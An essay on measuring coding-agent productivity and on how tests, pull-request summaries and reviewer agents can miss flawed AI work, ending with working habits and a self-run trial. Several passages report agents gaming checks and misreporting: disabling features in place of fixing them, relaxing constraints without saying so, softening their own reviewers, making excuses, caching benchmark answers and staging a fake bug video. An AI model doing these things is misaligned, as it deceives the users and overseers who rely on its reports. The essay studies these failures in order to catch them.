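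Kwa reports that in Anthropic's March 2026 survey of its staff, the median self-reported gain in output was 4 times, which is higher than Kwa's own estimate. Some of the difference could be real, because Kwa's estimate leaves out any help AI gives with tasks other than coding.

### Being faster and knowing it

Developers are probably faster with AI now than they were in early 2025, and many are probably faster than they would be without it. Both of the follow-up's estimates suggest this, and most of its known problems would make the gain look too small. The models have also improved a lot since then. But nobody has a trustworthy figure for the average speed gain. As of 16 November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a page of its less formal research updates, lists no new trial with developers.

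It is much less clear that developers can tell how much faster AI makes them. The only direct comparison of perceived and measured speed found that developers were, on average, wrong about whether AI helped at all. It involved 16 people using old tools, and nobody has repeated it with current agents. Developers' estimates may have improved with experience, or they may have become less accurate because someone running several agents at once has to imagine how long several tasks would have taken by hand.

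People can be wrong about the size of a gain and still be right that there is one. The median speedup in METR's survey was 3x, which means 67% less time. If the perception gap were still 39 points, the real time saving would be 28%, a speedup of about 1.4x. There is no particular reason to think the gap has stayed the same, but a 28% saving would be well worth having.

A developer who felt 20% faster in March 2025 may have been slower, while one who feels 20% faster today may be right or even underestimating the gain. The second developer isn't necessarily a better judge, since both could have the same feeling. Developers in the first trial were more reliable when they compared tasks with each other, so someone who thinks an agent helps more with tests than with design has better grounds for that belief than for any estimate of the total time saved.

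## Whether tests, summaries and AI reviewers expose the difference

Few users read all the code an agent writes. They usually judge the work by other signs, such as passing tests, a convincing summary or approval from a second AI. Tests, summaries and AI reviews can each reveal a poor result, but the agent that did the work often influences all three.

### What a passing test establishes

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. A faulty program can still pass if the author chose easy inputs or expected the wrong result.

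Tests can be too narrow. Maganti's 500 tests covered only the situations that he or the agent had thought of. Willison (2026) quotes a more recent example from Jacob Sansbury, whose team works on Spawn, an online game where players change the game world by typing requests. The team asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review and found that everything had stopped working. The model had turned off the insecure features instead of fixing them, so a test that tried to attack those features would probably have passed.

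Tests can also run the wrong code. In Greenblatt's async refactor, the old tests kept passing because they still called the old functions.

An agent that writes its own tests can repeat a coding mistake in the tests. Suppose a user asks for a program that deletes accounts nobody has used for a year, but the agent writes one that deletes accounts created more than a year ago. Its test creates an unused two-year-old account, runs the program and checks that the account was deleted. The test passes, but customers who joined two years ago and log in every day lose their accounts.

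Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Merged, Not Measured* that tests submitted with agents' work often couldn't detect whether the work had succeeded. They collected 1,262 changes that agents had proposed to make open-source software faster, then re-ran 30 merged ones that also changed tests. A good test for such a change should fail on the old code and pass on the new. In 28 cases the tests could run on the old code, and in 17 of those they passed on it too.

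In one case, the agent's test required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test would have passed even if the change had made the function 2,000 times slower.

Of the 30 changes, 18 delivered a real improvement, three improved the software by less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made it slower. In the median case, the tests had run 89% of the relevant changed lines, so a developer who checked only test coverage would have found little to worry about. But speed is harder to test than correctness, so tests for ordinary features may be better than these.

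Developers disagree about how good agents' tests are. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu finds that people who care about testing rate the tests agents write by default between worthless and marginally useful, and that the people who praise them had mostly done almost no testing before. The compiler engineer Em Chu told Luu that agents seem to aim for tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review".

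### Passing tests and mergeable code

Tests that people write and hide from the agent are a stronger check, because the agent can't fit them to its own work. METR has twice compared the results of such tests with what a project would accept.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The original developers took 1.3 hours per task on average and wrote tests for their own solutions. The agent passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found that none were ready to merge, including the four that had passed all the tests.

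| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were good at identifying submissions whose main function didn't work. They did little to reveal other problems, which were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish each of the four passing submissions, about a third of the time the task had originally taken. The agent had made real progress on these tasks, but a user who assumed that passing code was finished would have overestimated that progress.

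In the second, larger comparison, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects, who decide what gets merged, to review 296 patches by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for real software problems, and most of the patches had passed those tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, so some of their rejections reflected strict or inconsistent judgment rather than bad code.

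METR corrected for this by treating 68% as a perfect score. Going by its averages, the agents' patches passed the tests on about 58 of every 100 tasks, and maintainers would have accepted about 23. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives roughly 34, which is still about 24 points below the test score. METR concludes that maintainers wouldn't merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Some of the rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch didn't solve the problem or broke something else. But the agents had only one attempt, and METR thinks better instructions and feedback could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap is out of date.

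A failed test can also mislead, though this was rare in METR's study. Maintainers reviewed some failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. But OpenAI warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives the example of a test that requires an error message's exact wording and would reject an equally correct fix that worded it differently.

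A pass also doesn't show how the agent got its answer. In METR's first comparison, the agent sometimes found the original developer's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that benchmark gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly.

FrontierCode also tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, developed it. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the grading criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. One grading method runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they must fail. The tests in 17 of Qi and colleagues' cases wouldn't have met that standard.

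One task illustrates a fault that ordinary tests miss. Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, it used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there. Under the maintainers' criteria, this is a reason not to merge the code.

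In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The scores give partial credit for quality, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of the solutions. Cognition also sells a competing product and has kept the original tasks private, which makes its grading hard to check. Still, the results suggest that recent models often fall short of what maintainers want on difficult tasks. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 grew from 7 points to 17 on the new version, possibly because the easier criteria masked some of the difference.

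### What an agent's summary leaves out

Reviewers often start with the description of a pull request. Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived, and found that these descriptions grew by 76.8%. This was the only large effect of agents among the study's 11 measures. All three measures of testing improved slightly, and there was no sign that developers were putting less effort into coding.

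Reviews also became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Awan found the same pattern in a comparison group of 228 developers working in repositories with no agent activity, so she attributes it to wider changes in how people develop software. Some of these developers may have used AI privately, so the study can't rule out that AI contributed. It does show that a project's reviews can become laxer without agents submitting any code to it.

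Longer descriptions aren't necessarily less accurate. Willison (2026) calls the ones that agents write for him accurate and comprehensive in *Hide your slop PR descriptions behind &lt;details&gt;&lt;summary&gt;*. But he doesn't want to read them, even on his own projects, because reading one can take longer than it took the person to produce it. He now starts each pull request with a short introduction that he has approved, and hides the agent's full text in a section that readers can expand.

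In July, the software engineer Kenton Varda banned his team from using AI to write descriptions of code changes. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he complained that the AI's descriptions repeated details anyone could find in the code but omitted "the higher-level framing" needed to understand the change.

Qi and colleagues tested some of the claims in descriptions by running the code. Of the 30 merged changes they studied, ten promised a specific improvement, such as making a function 2.8 times as fast. Four achieved it, three fell short, and three brought no gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also altered the software's behavior in a way the description didn't mention. One affected a rate limiter, which stops any one client from using a service too often. After the change, the limiter let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active.

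This is compatible with Willison's experience. An agent can accurately describe the change it intended to make but omit a side effect it never noticed. Even a careful reader of the description wouldn't learn about the side effect.

Summaries are probably least reliable when they explain why something went wrong. In another post quoted by Willison, Armin Ronacher describes bug reports that people used an AI to rewrite. The person usually saw a real problem, but the AI adds guesses about its cause that are "more often than not inaccurate but always full of confidence". A maintainer may then spend time investigating a cause that the AI made up.

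Some developers ask agents for evidence as well as a description. In *What My Pull Requests Look Like Now*, Richard (2026) says his pull requests include before-and-after pictures of a page, or measurements of a speed-up. He thinks written descriptions are usually honest but aren't evidence, because the reviewer still has to reproduce what the author saw.

A picture or video is better evidence only if it comes from the real program. In 2025, Codex gave Luu a convincing video of a bug that it had staged in an artificial environment. He found this out only because the video felt wrong and he tried to reproduce the bug by hand.

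A clear pull request description also used to be indirect evidence that its writer understood the change. Laravel's *Why I think we should write our own PR descriptions* gives this as a reason to keep writing them by hand, even though Claude or Codex would normally produce something more comprehensive.

### How well a second AI can check the first

A reviewer agent is a separate AI instance that checks another agent's work. It starts without the first agent's long conversation, so it has no earlier claims of its own to defend, and it can read far more code than a person has time to read. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that such a reviewer gives a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work if he tells it to be critical and not to trust existing write-ups.

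On harder tasks, he found that when an agent started its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a much gentler review. Reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for. Even with that warning, they occasionally believed the first agent's write-up and judged the work sound when it contained the kind of cheating they had been told to find.

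Reviewers, too, often accepted excuses. If a reviewer pointed out a missing part, the first agent might reply that it was future work, a documented limitation, or impossible in the time available, although there was no time limit. Greenblatt found that agents were much more responsive when a human user merely hinted that something needed doing.

He also found that reviewers' ratings could track actual progress surprisingly poorly, partly because a run that cheats can accomplish less but look better. This matters most when someone uses the ratings to choose between attempts. Suppose ten agents try to speed up a program. Eight achieve honest gains of 5% to 15%, and two appear to make it twice as fast by storing the answers to the benchmark. If the reviewer misses the cheating, it will rate those two highest. A user who picks the top-rated attempt will then always get one that cheated, compared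 with a fifth of the time when picking at random.

Greenblatt didn't measure how often any of this happened, and he used models from early 2026. But the Remote Labor Index offers some support for his concern, because its automated judge accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

A small experiment by Qi and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They gave a language model 40 pairs of proposed code changes meant to improve speed. Both changes in a pair came from the same agent and the same project, but the project had merged one and rejected the other. Without knowing which was which, the model picked the merged one in 33 pairs, compared with the 20 expected from guessing.

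The model often gave sensible reasons. It judged that the description of the rejected change exaggerated the benefits in 14 pairs, and that the description of the merged change did so in seven. In one pair, it chose a simple 13-line change over one that touched ten files and was said, without measurements, to save more than 50 operations per frame of a video game. This suggests that a reviewer with access to the code can recognize when a description is exaggerated.

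The experiment tests an easier task than Greenblatt's reviews, though, because choosing the better of two changes doesn't require deciding whether either is good enough. The experiment also treated the maintainers' decisions as correct, even though they had merged changes that didn't make the software faster. A reviewer could agree with them every time and miss the same faults. The experiment supports Greenblatt's view that reviewers can judge simpler cases, but it doesn't test whether a persuasive write-up of difficult work would mislead them.

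Companies already rely on AI reviews for routine mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Code team, in a post that Willison quotes, says that Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before a person looks at them. Bakker (2026) argues in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews* that if a developer has checked a change thoroughly with agents, there is little point in having colleagues look for bugs in it again. He still expects that developer to understand the change and its risks.

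Reviewer agents also report problems that don't exist, as AMCAM complained. Luu reduced these false alarms by having several agents check each suspected bug independently. Giving the agents different roles, including one that argues against the others, worked better than asking the same question repeatedly for the same cost. He also got better results when some agents examined a video of the bug and others examined the code that produced the video.

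### Which checks are independent of the agent

A check is independent to the extent that the agent's mistakes and exaggerations can't affect its result. The signals users rely on differ a great deal in how independent they are.

| Signal | What the agent can influence |
|---|---|
| Its closing message or description | Everything in it |
| Tests it wrote | The inputs and the expected results |
| A reviewer it started | The reviewer's instructions and the account of the work |
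| A reviewer the user started | The account of the work, unless the reviewer sees only the request and the code |
| Existing tests | Whether they still run the relevant code, and the tests themselves if it can edit them |
| Hidden tests written by other people | Very little |
| Someone using the software for its real purpose | Very little, apart from what they expect |

Adding more checks helps much less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewer agents each miss 30% of faults. Together they would miss only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 30% if they all missed the same faults.

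But reviewers that use the same model and read the same misleading write-up probably miss some of the same faults. Suppose none of them can detect a particular 20% of faults, and each misses one in eight of the others by chance. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but adding more reviewers can't bring the combined miss rate below 20%.

| Checks | Faults that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% |
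| Three reviewers with unrelated mistakes | 2.7% |
| Three reviewers with a shared blind spot | 20.2% |
| Ten reviewers with a shared blind spot | 20% |
| One reviewer and one unrelated check that also misses 30% | 9% |

In this example, adding one unrelated check is more useful than adding nine similar reviewers. Luu's experience with different roles suggests the same, although he was trying to reduce false alarms rather than missed faults. Agents with different roles may still share the same model's weaknesses, so they are only partly independent.

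Luu's strongest example comes from his time at Centaur, a processor design company. About 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran tests, most of them with new, randomly generated inputs. The company didn't normally review code, and it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Random inputs can expose situations that neither the programmer nor the tester thought of. An agent can write the program that generates these inputs, but Luu finds that it leaves basic gaps unless someone directs it, so the agent still influences what gets tested.

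An independent check can also be too narrow. METR's hidden tests were almost entirely independent of the agents, yet maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed. The tests checked the software's behaviour, while the maintainers also cared whether they could keep working with the code.

Human reviewers aren't necessarily independent either. A reviewer who reads the agent's description first may look only for the problems it mentions, and one who sees that the tests pass may not ask what they test. In Qi and colleagues' data, projects merged 55% of agents' pull requests with tests and 58% of those without. Including tests didn't seem to affect whether people in those projects accepted a pull request, and acceptance didn't mean that anyone had checked the pull request's main claim.

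## Working habits that separate apparent from actual progress

Suppose a developer maintains the internal website of a chain of shops. One page lists every order a branch took in a month, with totals, and takes 7.6 seconds to load for the busiest branch. The developer wants to use a coding agent to get the load time under one second. This job is ordinary enough to show where each habit applies and how much work it adds.

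### Before the first prompt

The developer writes a short note before opening the agent.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What result do I want? | The page shows a branch's full month in under a second |
| How will I check it? | Load it on a copy of the live data and compare the totals with the old page |
| What is it worth? | About 13 hours of managers' time a year |
| When do I stop? | After three hours of my own time, finished or not |

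The third answer is a rough calculation. Twelve managers each open the page five times a day, and each visit would be about seven seconds shorter. That saves seven minutes a day, or about 26 hours over 220 working days. The developer halves the figure to 13 hours because managers can do other things while they wait. If only one manager used the page, the job would save about an hour a year, and the developer should probably skip it.

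Estimating a task's value helps people avoid the problem Collinsworth described, in which an agent makes old to-dos so easy that people stop asking whether they matter. Writing down the intended result helps them stick to a goal. Max Bittker, whose startup builds practice environments for training AI models, told Luu that people without a strong idea of what they want, or of when they are done, may keep changing the requirements with the agent and end up "going nowhere in particular".

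The evidence for both habits comes from practitioners, and nobody seems to have tested them in a trial. Writing the note takes about ten minutes. It suits a task like fixing a slow page better than an exploratory experiment, for which the developer might write down only a question and a time limit.

The words "full month" in the note are important because an agent could easily get this page under a second by loading only the first 50 orders. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that when a hard task has fuzzy or complex constraints, agents very often relax them and don't always mention it.

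Setting a time limit in advance means users don't have to decide when to stop while they're tired. In *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*, Maganti describes wanting "just one more prompt" late at night, even when he knew it probably wouldn't work. As he got tired, his prompts became vague and the results got worse, so he tried again and got more tired. A limit will sometimes make people stop just before a solution, but they can resume the next day.

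The developer should keep this limit out of the prompt. Greenblatt found that agents used a budget as an excuse to finish early, and that even a hint of urgency could have the same effect.

### While the agent works

The developer asks why the page is slow. The agent immediately answers that the database lacks an index (a sorted list that helps it find records quickly) and offers to add one.

This explanation is plausible, but the developer asks the agent to prove it by timing each part of the page. Luu recommends this habit. When he asked agents when a bug had been introduced, they gave a completely wrong explanation perhaps half the time, even after several independent rounds of analysis. Making them run code to test their explanations removed most of the wrong ones, and worked better than having several agents check each other's reasoning. These are one user's impressions, but the habit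 takes little effort where a quick test exists.

The timings suggest that the page is slow because it fetches 1,400 orders and then queries the database separately for each customer's name. At five milliseconds per query, that takes seven seconds, while everything else takes 0.6 seconds. An index on the orders would have made hardly any difference.

The agent now suggests either fetching all the names in one request or calculating every report overnight and storing the results. The second option would make the page extremely fast, but managers wouldn't see today's orders. The developer asks two managers, learns that they check today's orders every morning, and chooses the single request.

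Making this decision oneself counters the false sense of clarity that a well-written plan can give. The main evidence is Maganti's second attempt, in which he made the decisions himself and kept the code. He had also learned a lot from his first attempt, so the new method doesn't explain all of the improvement. The habit takes more time and requires some knowledge of the subject. A developer who knows little about databases could first ask the agent for the strongest objection to each option.

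The developer reads the agent's change, about 25 lines, before asking for anything else. Maganti made a habit of reading new code immediately and asking himself how he would have done it differently. When he lost track of the code, he could no longer give short, exact instructions. He had to describe a part of the program by what it did, and the agent sometimes changed the wrong part.

Small changes make code review manageable, but reviewers may still not read carefully. The blog post *Some thoughts on LLM coding* warns that reviewers are used to trusting the details of a colleague's work after working together for a while. That trust is risky with an agent, which can repeat a mistake in the next session after being corrected.

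An agent wrote half a dozen similar page functions for a private web app, each with a slightly different structure. When asked to tidy them, it failed to identify what they had in common. After a closer look, the post's author rewrote them by hand in under an hour and reduced the code to a tenth of its length.

Reading every change limits how much an agent can usefully produce, a real drawback on a large project. Luu would rather spend the time on testing, and is comfortable releasing code that no person has read. His approach can work very well when developers can define correct behaviour. It helps less if someone expects to change the code by hand, because tests of what a program does won't show that two functions would have been better than six.

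### Running the real page

The agent reports that the page now loads in 0.04 seconds and that all tests pass. Its test used 20 invented orders.

Greenblatt finds agents very reluctant to test a finished program end to end, from the user's first action to the final result. They tend to write narrow tests they can be confident of passing, and even when he explicitly asks for end-to-end testing, they do it surprisingly badly. He suspects that training taught them to associate failing tests with low scores, though he also thinks they may simply be bad at this kind of testing.

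So the developer opens the page in a browser, using a copy of the live data. The busiest branch loads in 0.7 seconds, but a smaller branch with 400 returned orders takes 2.7 seconds because the page still requests the details of each return separately. The agent fixes this the same way.

This check addresses both overselling and the user's own excitement, since a summary doesn't affect how fast the page loads. It took the developer five minutes. It would take much more work for software that controls a machine or sends money, because someone would first have to build a safe copy of the real setting.

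### Testing against the old page

Loading a few branches shows that the page is fast, but not that it is correct. To check correctness, the developer can follow Luu, who prefers tests with randomly generated inputs to handwritten tests. He argues that running the same test a thousand times a day is much less likely to find a bug than running a thousand different tests.

Random inputs are useful only if there is a way to check the output. Here the old page is slow but correct, so its results can be used to check the new version. The developer has the agent write a program that picks a random branch and month, runs both versions, and stops if the orders or totals differ.

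After several hundred comparisons, the program finds a month in which the new page shows one order fewer than the old one. The missing order came from a guest with no customer record, and the new request returns only orders with a matching record.

Suppose one branch-month in 200 contains an order like this. Someone who checks ten branch-months chosen without this problem in mind has about a 95% chance of finding none. If they check 1,000 random branch-months, that chance falls below 1%.

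The developer keeps the failing month as a permanent test. Luu's former employer, Centaur, did the same with tests that had found bugs. Running all of them eventually took three months on the company's machines, so the engineers ran a ten-minute selection before each change.

In Luu's experience, this kind of testing generally finds more bugs, faster and with fewer false alarms, than asking an AI to look for them. He convinced others to try it, including Dennis Snell, who with a teammate found bugs in their own code, the three big web browsers and the HTML specification. These reports come from people who liked the method, and someone who tried it and found nothing would have had less reason to tell him.

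The developer has to tell the agent to include guests, refunds and months with no orders, because the test programs agents write by default miss basic cases. Luu estimates that testing took about 55% of the total effort at Centaur. Most teams wouldn't put that much effort into testing, but a comparison with an old version can take less than an hour to set up. A new feature has no old version to compare with, so the developer would have to find rules that must always hold, such as daily totals adding up to the monthly total.

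### Two questions for the agent

Before accepting the work, the developer asks two direct questions.

1. Did you complete every instruction?
2. Do you notice any problems with the result?

Greenblatt often got honest answers to questions like these, even from agents that had just claimed success or failed to mention a flaw. In the invented session, the agent replies that it never timed the page just after a restart, when the database is slowest. The developer does so and gets 0.9 seconds.

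The questions address misleading reports and take less than a minute. They can also prompt the agent to report a problem that doesn't exist, so the developer should check a reported problem as carefully as a claim of success. The agent also can't report a fault it hasn't detected, so it probably wouldn't have mentioned the missing guest order.

Turning the questions into a long checklist for the agent to complete by itself may not work well. Greenblatt tried this at length with Opus 4.5, which often stopped before finishing large tasks.

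He began with written instructions to work thoroughly and not stop early, but the agent often ignored them. A checklist to go through before exiting helped a little, and requiring a second agent to review the work helped more, though the first agent still made excuses to the reviewer. It also fixed some problems and then skipped the remaining steps, so he made it restart the checklist after every fix. When he told it to deal with problems, it sometimes just documented them, and he had to insist that it fix them.

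The final system mostly solved the problem, but it slowed the work and added bloat. Greenblatt's overall impression was that, with Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the model spent too much time going through the steps unproductively. Without one, it still skipped parts of the task for no good reason. He settled on a shorter checklist, with a separate agent to review what had happened and a fresh one to do whatever was missing.

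This was one person's experience with hard tasks that ran for hours without supervision, and newer models may respond differently. Working through a checklist can also look like progress. An agent that ticks off 30 items for a page with 45 changed lines has probably spent more effort on the list than the job needed. When a person is present, the two questions and a look at the real page should usually be enough.

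### Explaining the result

Finally, the developer closes the agent's window and writes a few sentences from memory:

*The page was slow because it asked the database for each customer and each return separately. It now asks for each kind of record once. Guests have no customer record, so the request must keep orders without one. The page will slow down again if someone adds another detail that it fetches order by order.*

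The last sentence is the most useful because it will help the next person who changes the page. If the developer couldn't write it, that would be a reason to reread the code or question the agent further.

This habit addresses the illusion of explanatory depth. It has the best experimental support of any habit in the session, although Rozenblit and Keil's experiments tested people's understanding of zippers and can openers rather than an agent's code.

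The explanation takes about five minutes to write, which isn't worthwhile for a script that someone will run once and delete. A correct explanation also doesn't make the page more valuable.

### When the goal is insight

AMCAM's complaint was partly about sessions that gave a feeling of clarity without much insight. Such a session may not produce a page to load, so the user should instead check whether they can state a prediction, a decision or an explanation that they couldn't have given before.

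Memory is unreliable here because an idea can seem familiar as soon as someone has read it. Before the session, the user should therefore write down their best answer and how sure they are of it. Afterwards, they should write a new answer without looking at the chat. For flashcard software like AMCAM's, the results might look like this.

| | Only sounds like insight | Would pass the check |
|---|---|---|
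| Prediction | "The schedule should adapt to each learner." | "Learners who miss a card will remember it better next week if they see it again tomorrow than if they see it again in ten minutes." |
| Decision | "We need to balance simplicity and flexibility." | "I'll drop custom schedules, because nobody could tell me when they would use one." |
| Explanation | "The CRDT takes care of conflicts." | "If one device deletes a card while another edits it, the card stays, because losing someone's writing is worse than seeing an unwanted card." |

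The statements on the left could come from almost any planning session, and no later result could prove them wrong. Those on the right commit the user to claims that can be tested. The prediction may well be false, but AMCAM could find out by trying both schedules.

Some of Maganti's sessions would have passed this check. He says that of all the ways he used AI, research gave him the most value for his time. When the agent taught him the layout method for his formatter, he kept asking "but why does this work?" until he understood it. His weeks of exploring architectures might have failed the check within a day or two if he had tried to write down which design he had chosen and why.

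Passing the check shows only that the session changed the user's mind. An agent can persuade someone of a precise but mistaken idea, so the prediction needs a test that neither the user nor the agent controls.

Luu used agents to build a program that plays the board game Azul when he knew nothing about game-playing programs. The agents' first suggested directions were all bad. Testing each version against earlier ones was also a misleading way to measure progress. He found it very easy to make a series of changes that let the program beat all its predecessors, and it appeared to gain 1,000 or 2,000 points on the Elo scale used in chess, without getting any better against people or programs with a different style. By watching other measures and choosing the fixes himself, he had a very strong player after about 20 hours of his own time. The Azul world champion said the program seemed stronger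 than he was.

Nobody has tested the written check on users of coding agents, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments on explanation. It also slightly undervalues slow thinking, because a confusing session sometimes proves useful a week later. Ruling out an option the user had taken seriously should count in a session's favour. But someone whose answers haven't changed after three long sessions should probably consult a book or a colleague, or run an experiment.

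### A trial on one's own tasks

None of these habits shows whether the agent saves time. The developer could have combined the database requests by hand, perhaps in two hours. The most direct way to find out is to run a small version of METR's trial, tossing a coin to decide which tasks to do with an agent.

1. Choose the next task from the ordinary list of work, and define what counts as finished.
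2. Forecast how long it would take by hand, and write the figure down.
3. Toss a coin. Use the agent for heads and work by hand for tails.
4. Record all the time spent, including review and any repairs in the following two weeks.
5. Repeat until there are 40 tasks, and don't drop any of them.

The developer has to make the forecast before the toss. Otherwise they might unconsciously give longer forecasts to tasks that the agent will do, which would make the agent look faster. It also helps to guess, after each task with the agent, how much time the agent saved. The developer can then compare these guesses with the measured result.

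For each task, the developer calculates the natural logarithm of the actual time divided by the forecast time. A task forecast at 60 minutes scores 0.22 if it takes 75 minutes and −0.29 if it takes 45. With logarithms, taking twice as long and taking half as long count as errors of equal size, and one disastrous task doesn't dominate the average.

Suppose the average score is −0.10 for tasks with the agent and 0.15 for tasks without it. The difference is −0.25, and *e* to that power is 0.78, so tasks seem to take 22% less time with the agent.

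The next question is how much of this could be luck. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, which means that about two-thirds of the tasks with a 60-minute forecast take between 33 and 109 minutes. With 20 tasks in each group, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × 0.6 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.37

If the agent made no difference, the trial could still easily give any result from 31% less time to 45% more. The measured saving of 22% is well inside that range. With the same margin around the measured result, the true effect could be anything from 46% less time to 13% more.

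| Tasks in the trial | Results that luck could easily produce |
|---|---|
| 40 | 31% less time to 45% more |
| 100 | 21% less to 27% more |
| 250 | 14% less to 16% more |

A trial of 40 tasks can reliably detect only large effects. It has about a 95% chance of detecting the effect if the agent halves the time, but only about a one-in-five chance if the agent saves 20%.

Mike Judge, a developer, ran a trial on himself in 2025 to test AI's effect on his speed. In *Where's the Shovelware?*, Judge (2025) recalls telling someone that AI made him about 25% faster, a week before he read about METR's results and began to doubt it. For each task, he estimated the time it would take, tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI, and timed himself. *AI and Software Productivity* quotes him as saying that after six weeks the data showed no statistically significant difference, and that he would have needed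 another four months to learn whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down.

Six weeks of careful records weren't enough to confirm or rule out the 25% figure that he had been confident enough to tell someone about, so AI may still have had an effect. He used the tools of 2025, and someone repeating the trial today might find a larger effect, which would be easier to detect.

Impressions from a few sessions are even less reliable. Luu tested "caveman mode", a popular add-on that makes an agent write very tersely to save money. After two runs of one task, the average cost was $12.45 with the add-on and $40.38 without it, a saving of 69%. After 50 runs, the saving had shrunk to 26%. On two other tasks, the add-on seemed to give slightly worse results.

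Luu could leave a computer to repeat the same task 50 times, but a person who repeats a task remembers the first attempt, so a personal trial needs many different tasks.

The trial adds 20 hours of work if each of the 20 tasks done by hand takes two hours and the agent would have halved that time. That may be reasonable for someone deciding whether to change how a whole team works, but the trial measures only speed gain on tasks the developer would have done anyway. To learn about value gain, the developer could look back after three months at everything they built with the agent and count what people still use.

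### What a team should count

A manager can automatically count a team's tokens, lines of code and pull requests, but finding out whether anyone benefited takes work. Suppose a second developer had taken on the slow page and accepted the agent's suggestion to calculate every report overnight.

| Measure | One request for each kind of record | Overnight reports |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 2 million | 60 million |
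| Lines changed | 45 | 2,400 |
| Pull requests merged | 2 | 9 |
| Managers using the new page a month later | 12 | 2 |

The second developer is far ahead on the first three measures, but most of the managers have gone back to the old page because they need to see today's orders.

People also change their behaviour once they know what their employer counts. In May 2026, the Financial Times found that Amazon employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told them that their rank wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

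An employee at Meta built a similar leaderboard, called Claudeonomics. It ranked about 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per worker. Token counts alone don't measure whether the workers built anything useful.

Amazon closed its leaderboard, Kirorank, in May. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting how much AI their staff could use. A limit controls spending, but it is no better than a leaderboard as a guide to value. It would restrict an engineer who uses a lot of tokens to do excellent work as much as one who uses them on pointless tasks.

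Lines of code are still a popular boast. In August, Amazon's website published an article by the company's head of human resources, *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* (Galetti, 2026). According to the headline, she then wrote 100,000 lines with AI. Returning to programming after so long is impressive, but the number doesn't indicate how much of the code anyone needed.

Two months later, the same website published a memo to the company's software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), which called such measures "deeply flawed". Terkowitz says that counts of tokens, tool adoption, code changes and reviews are disconnected from what matters, and that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. He prefers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes for customers, the business and the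 team.

The memo keeps the counts, though. Terkowitz says they correlate well with the outputs Amazon cares about, and he expects this to continue for some time. Roytburg quotes a stronger claim from Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive" as a result.

Good engineers may use more tokens because they have more worth building. If so, pushing everyone else to use more wouldn't produce the same results. The correlation between token use and useful work can also weaken once the token count becomes a target, because people can raise the count without doing the work that used to go with it.

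Token counts are safer as a reason to ask questions. In *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Terkowitz suggests managers look at the team members who use AI least and most, and find out why the first group uses it so little and whether the second group's output has risen to match. Terkowitz also tells engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing". An engineer who believes this has less reason to run an agent for show.

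To count finished and used work, a team could randomly pick 20 changes it merged a month or two ago. For each one, it would check whether users have it, whether they use it, and how much time colleagues spent reviewing and repairing it. That time matters because the person who made a change may not be the one who has to review or repair it. Osmonbekov reports that Shopify's Lütke complained in September of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more work.

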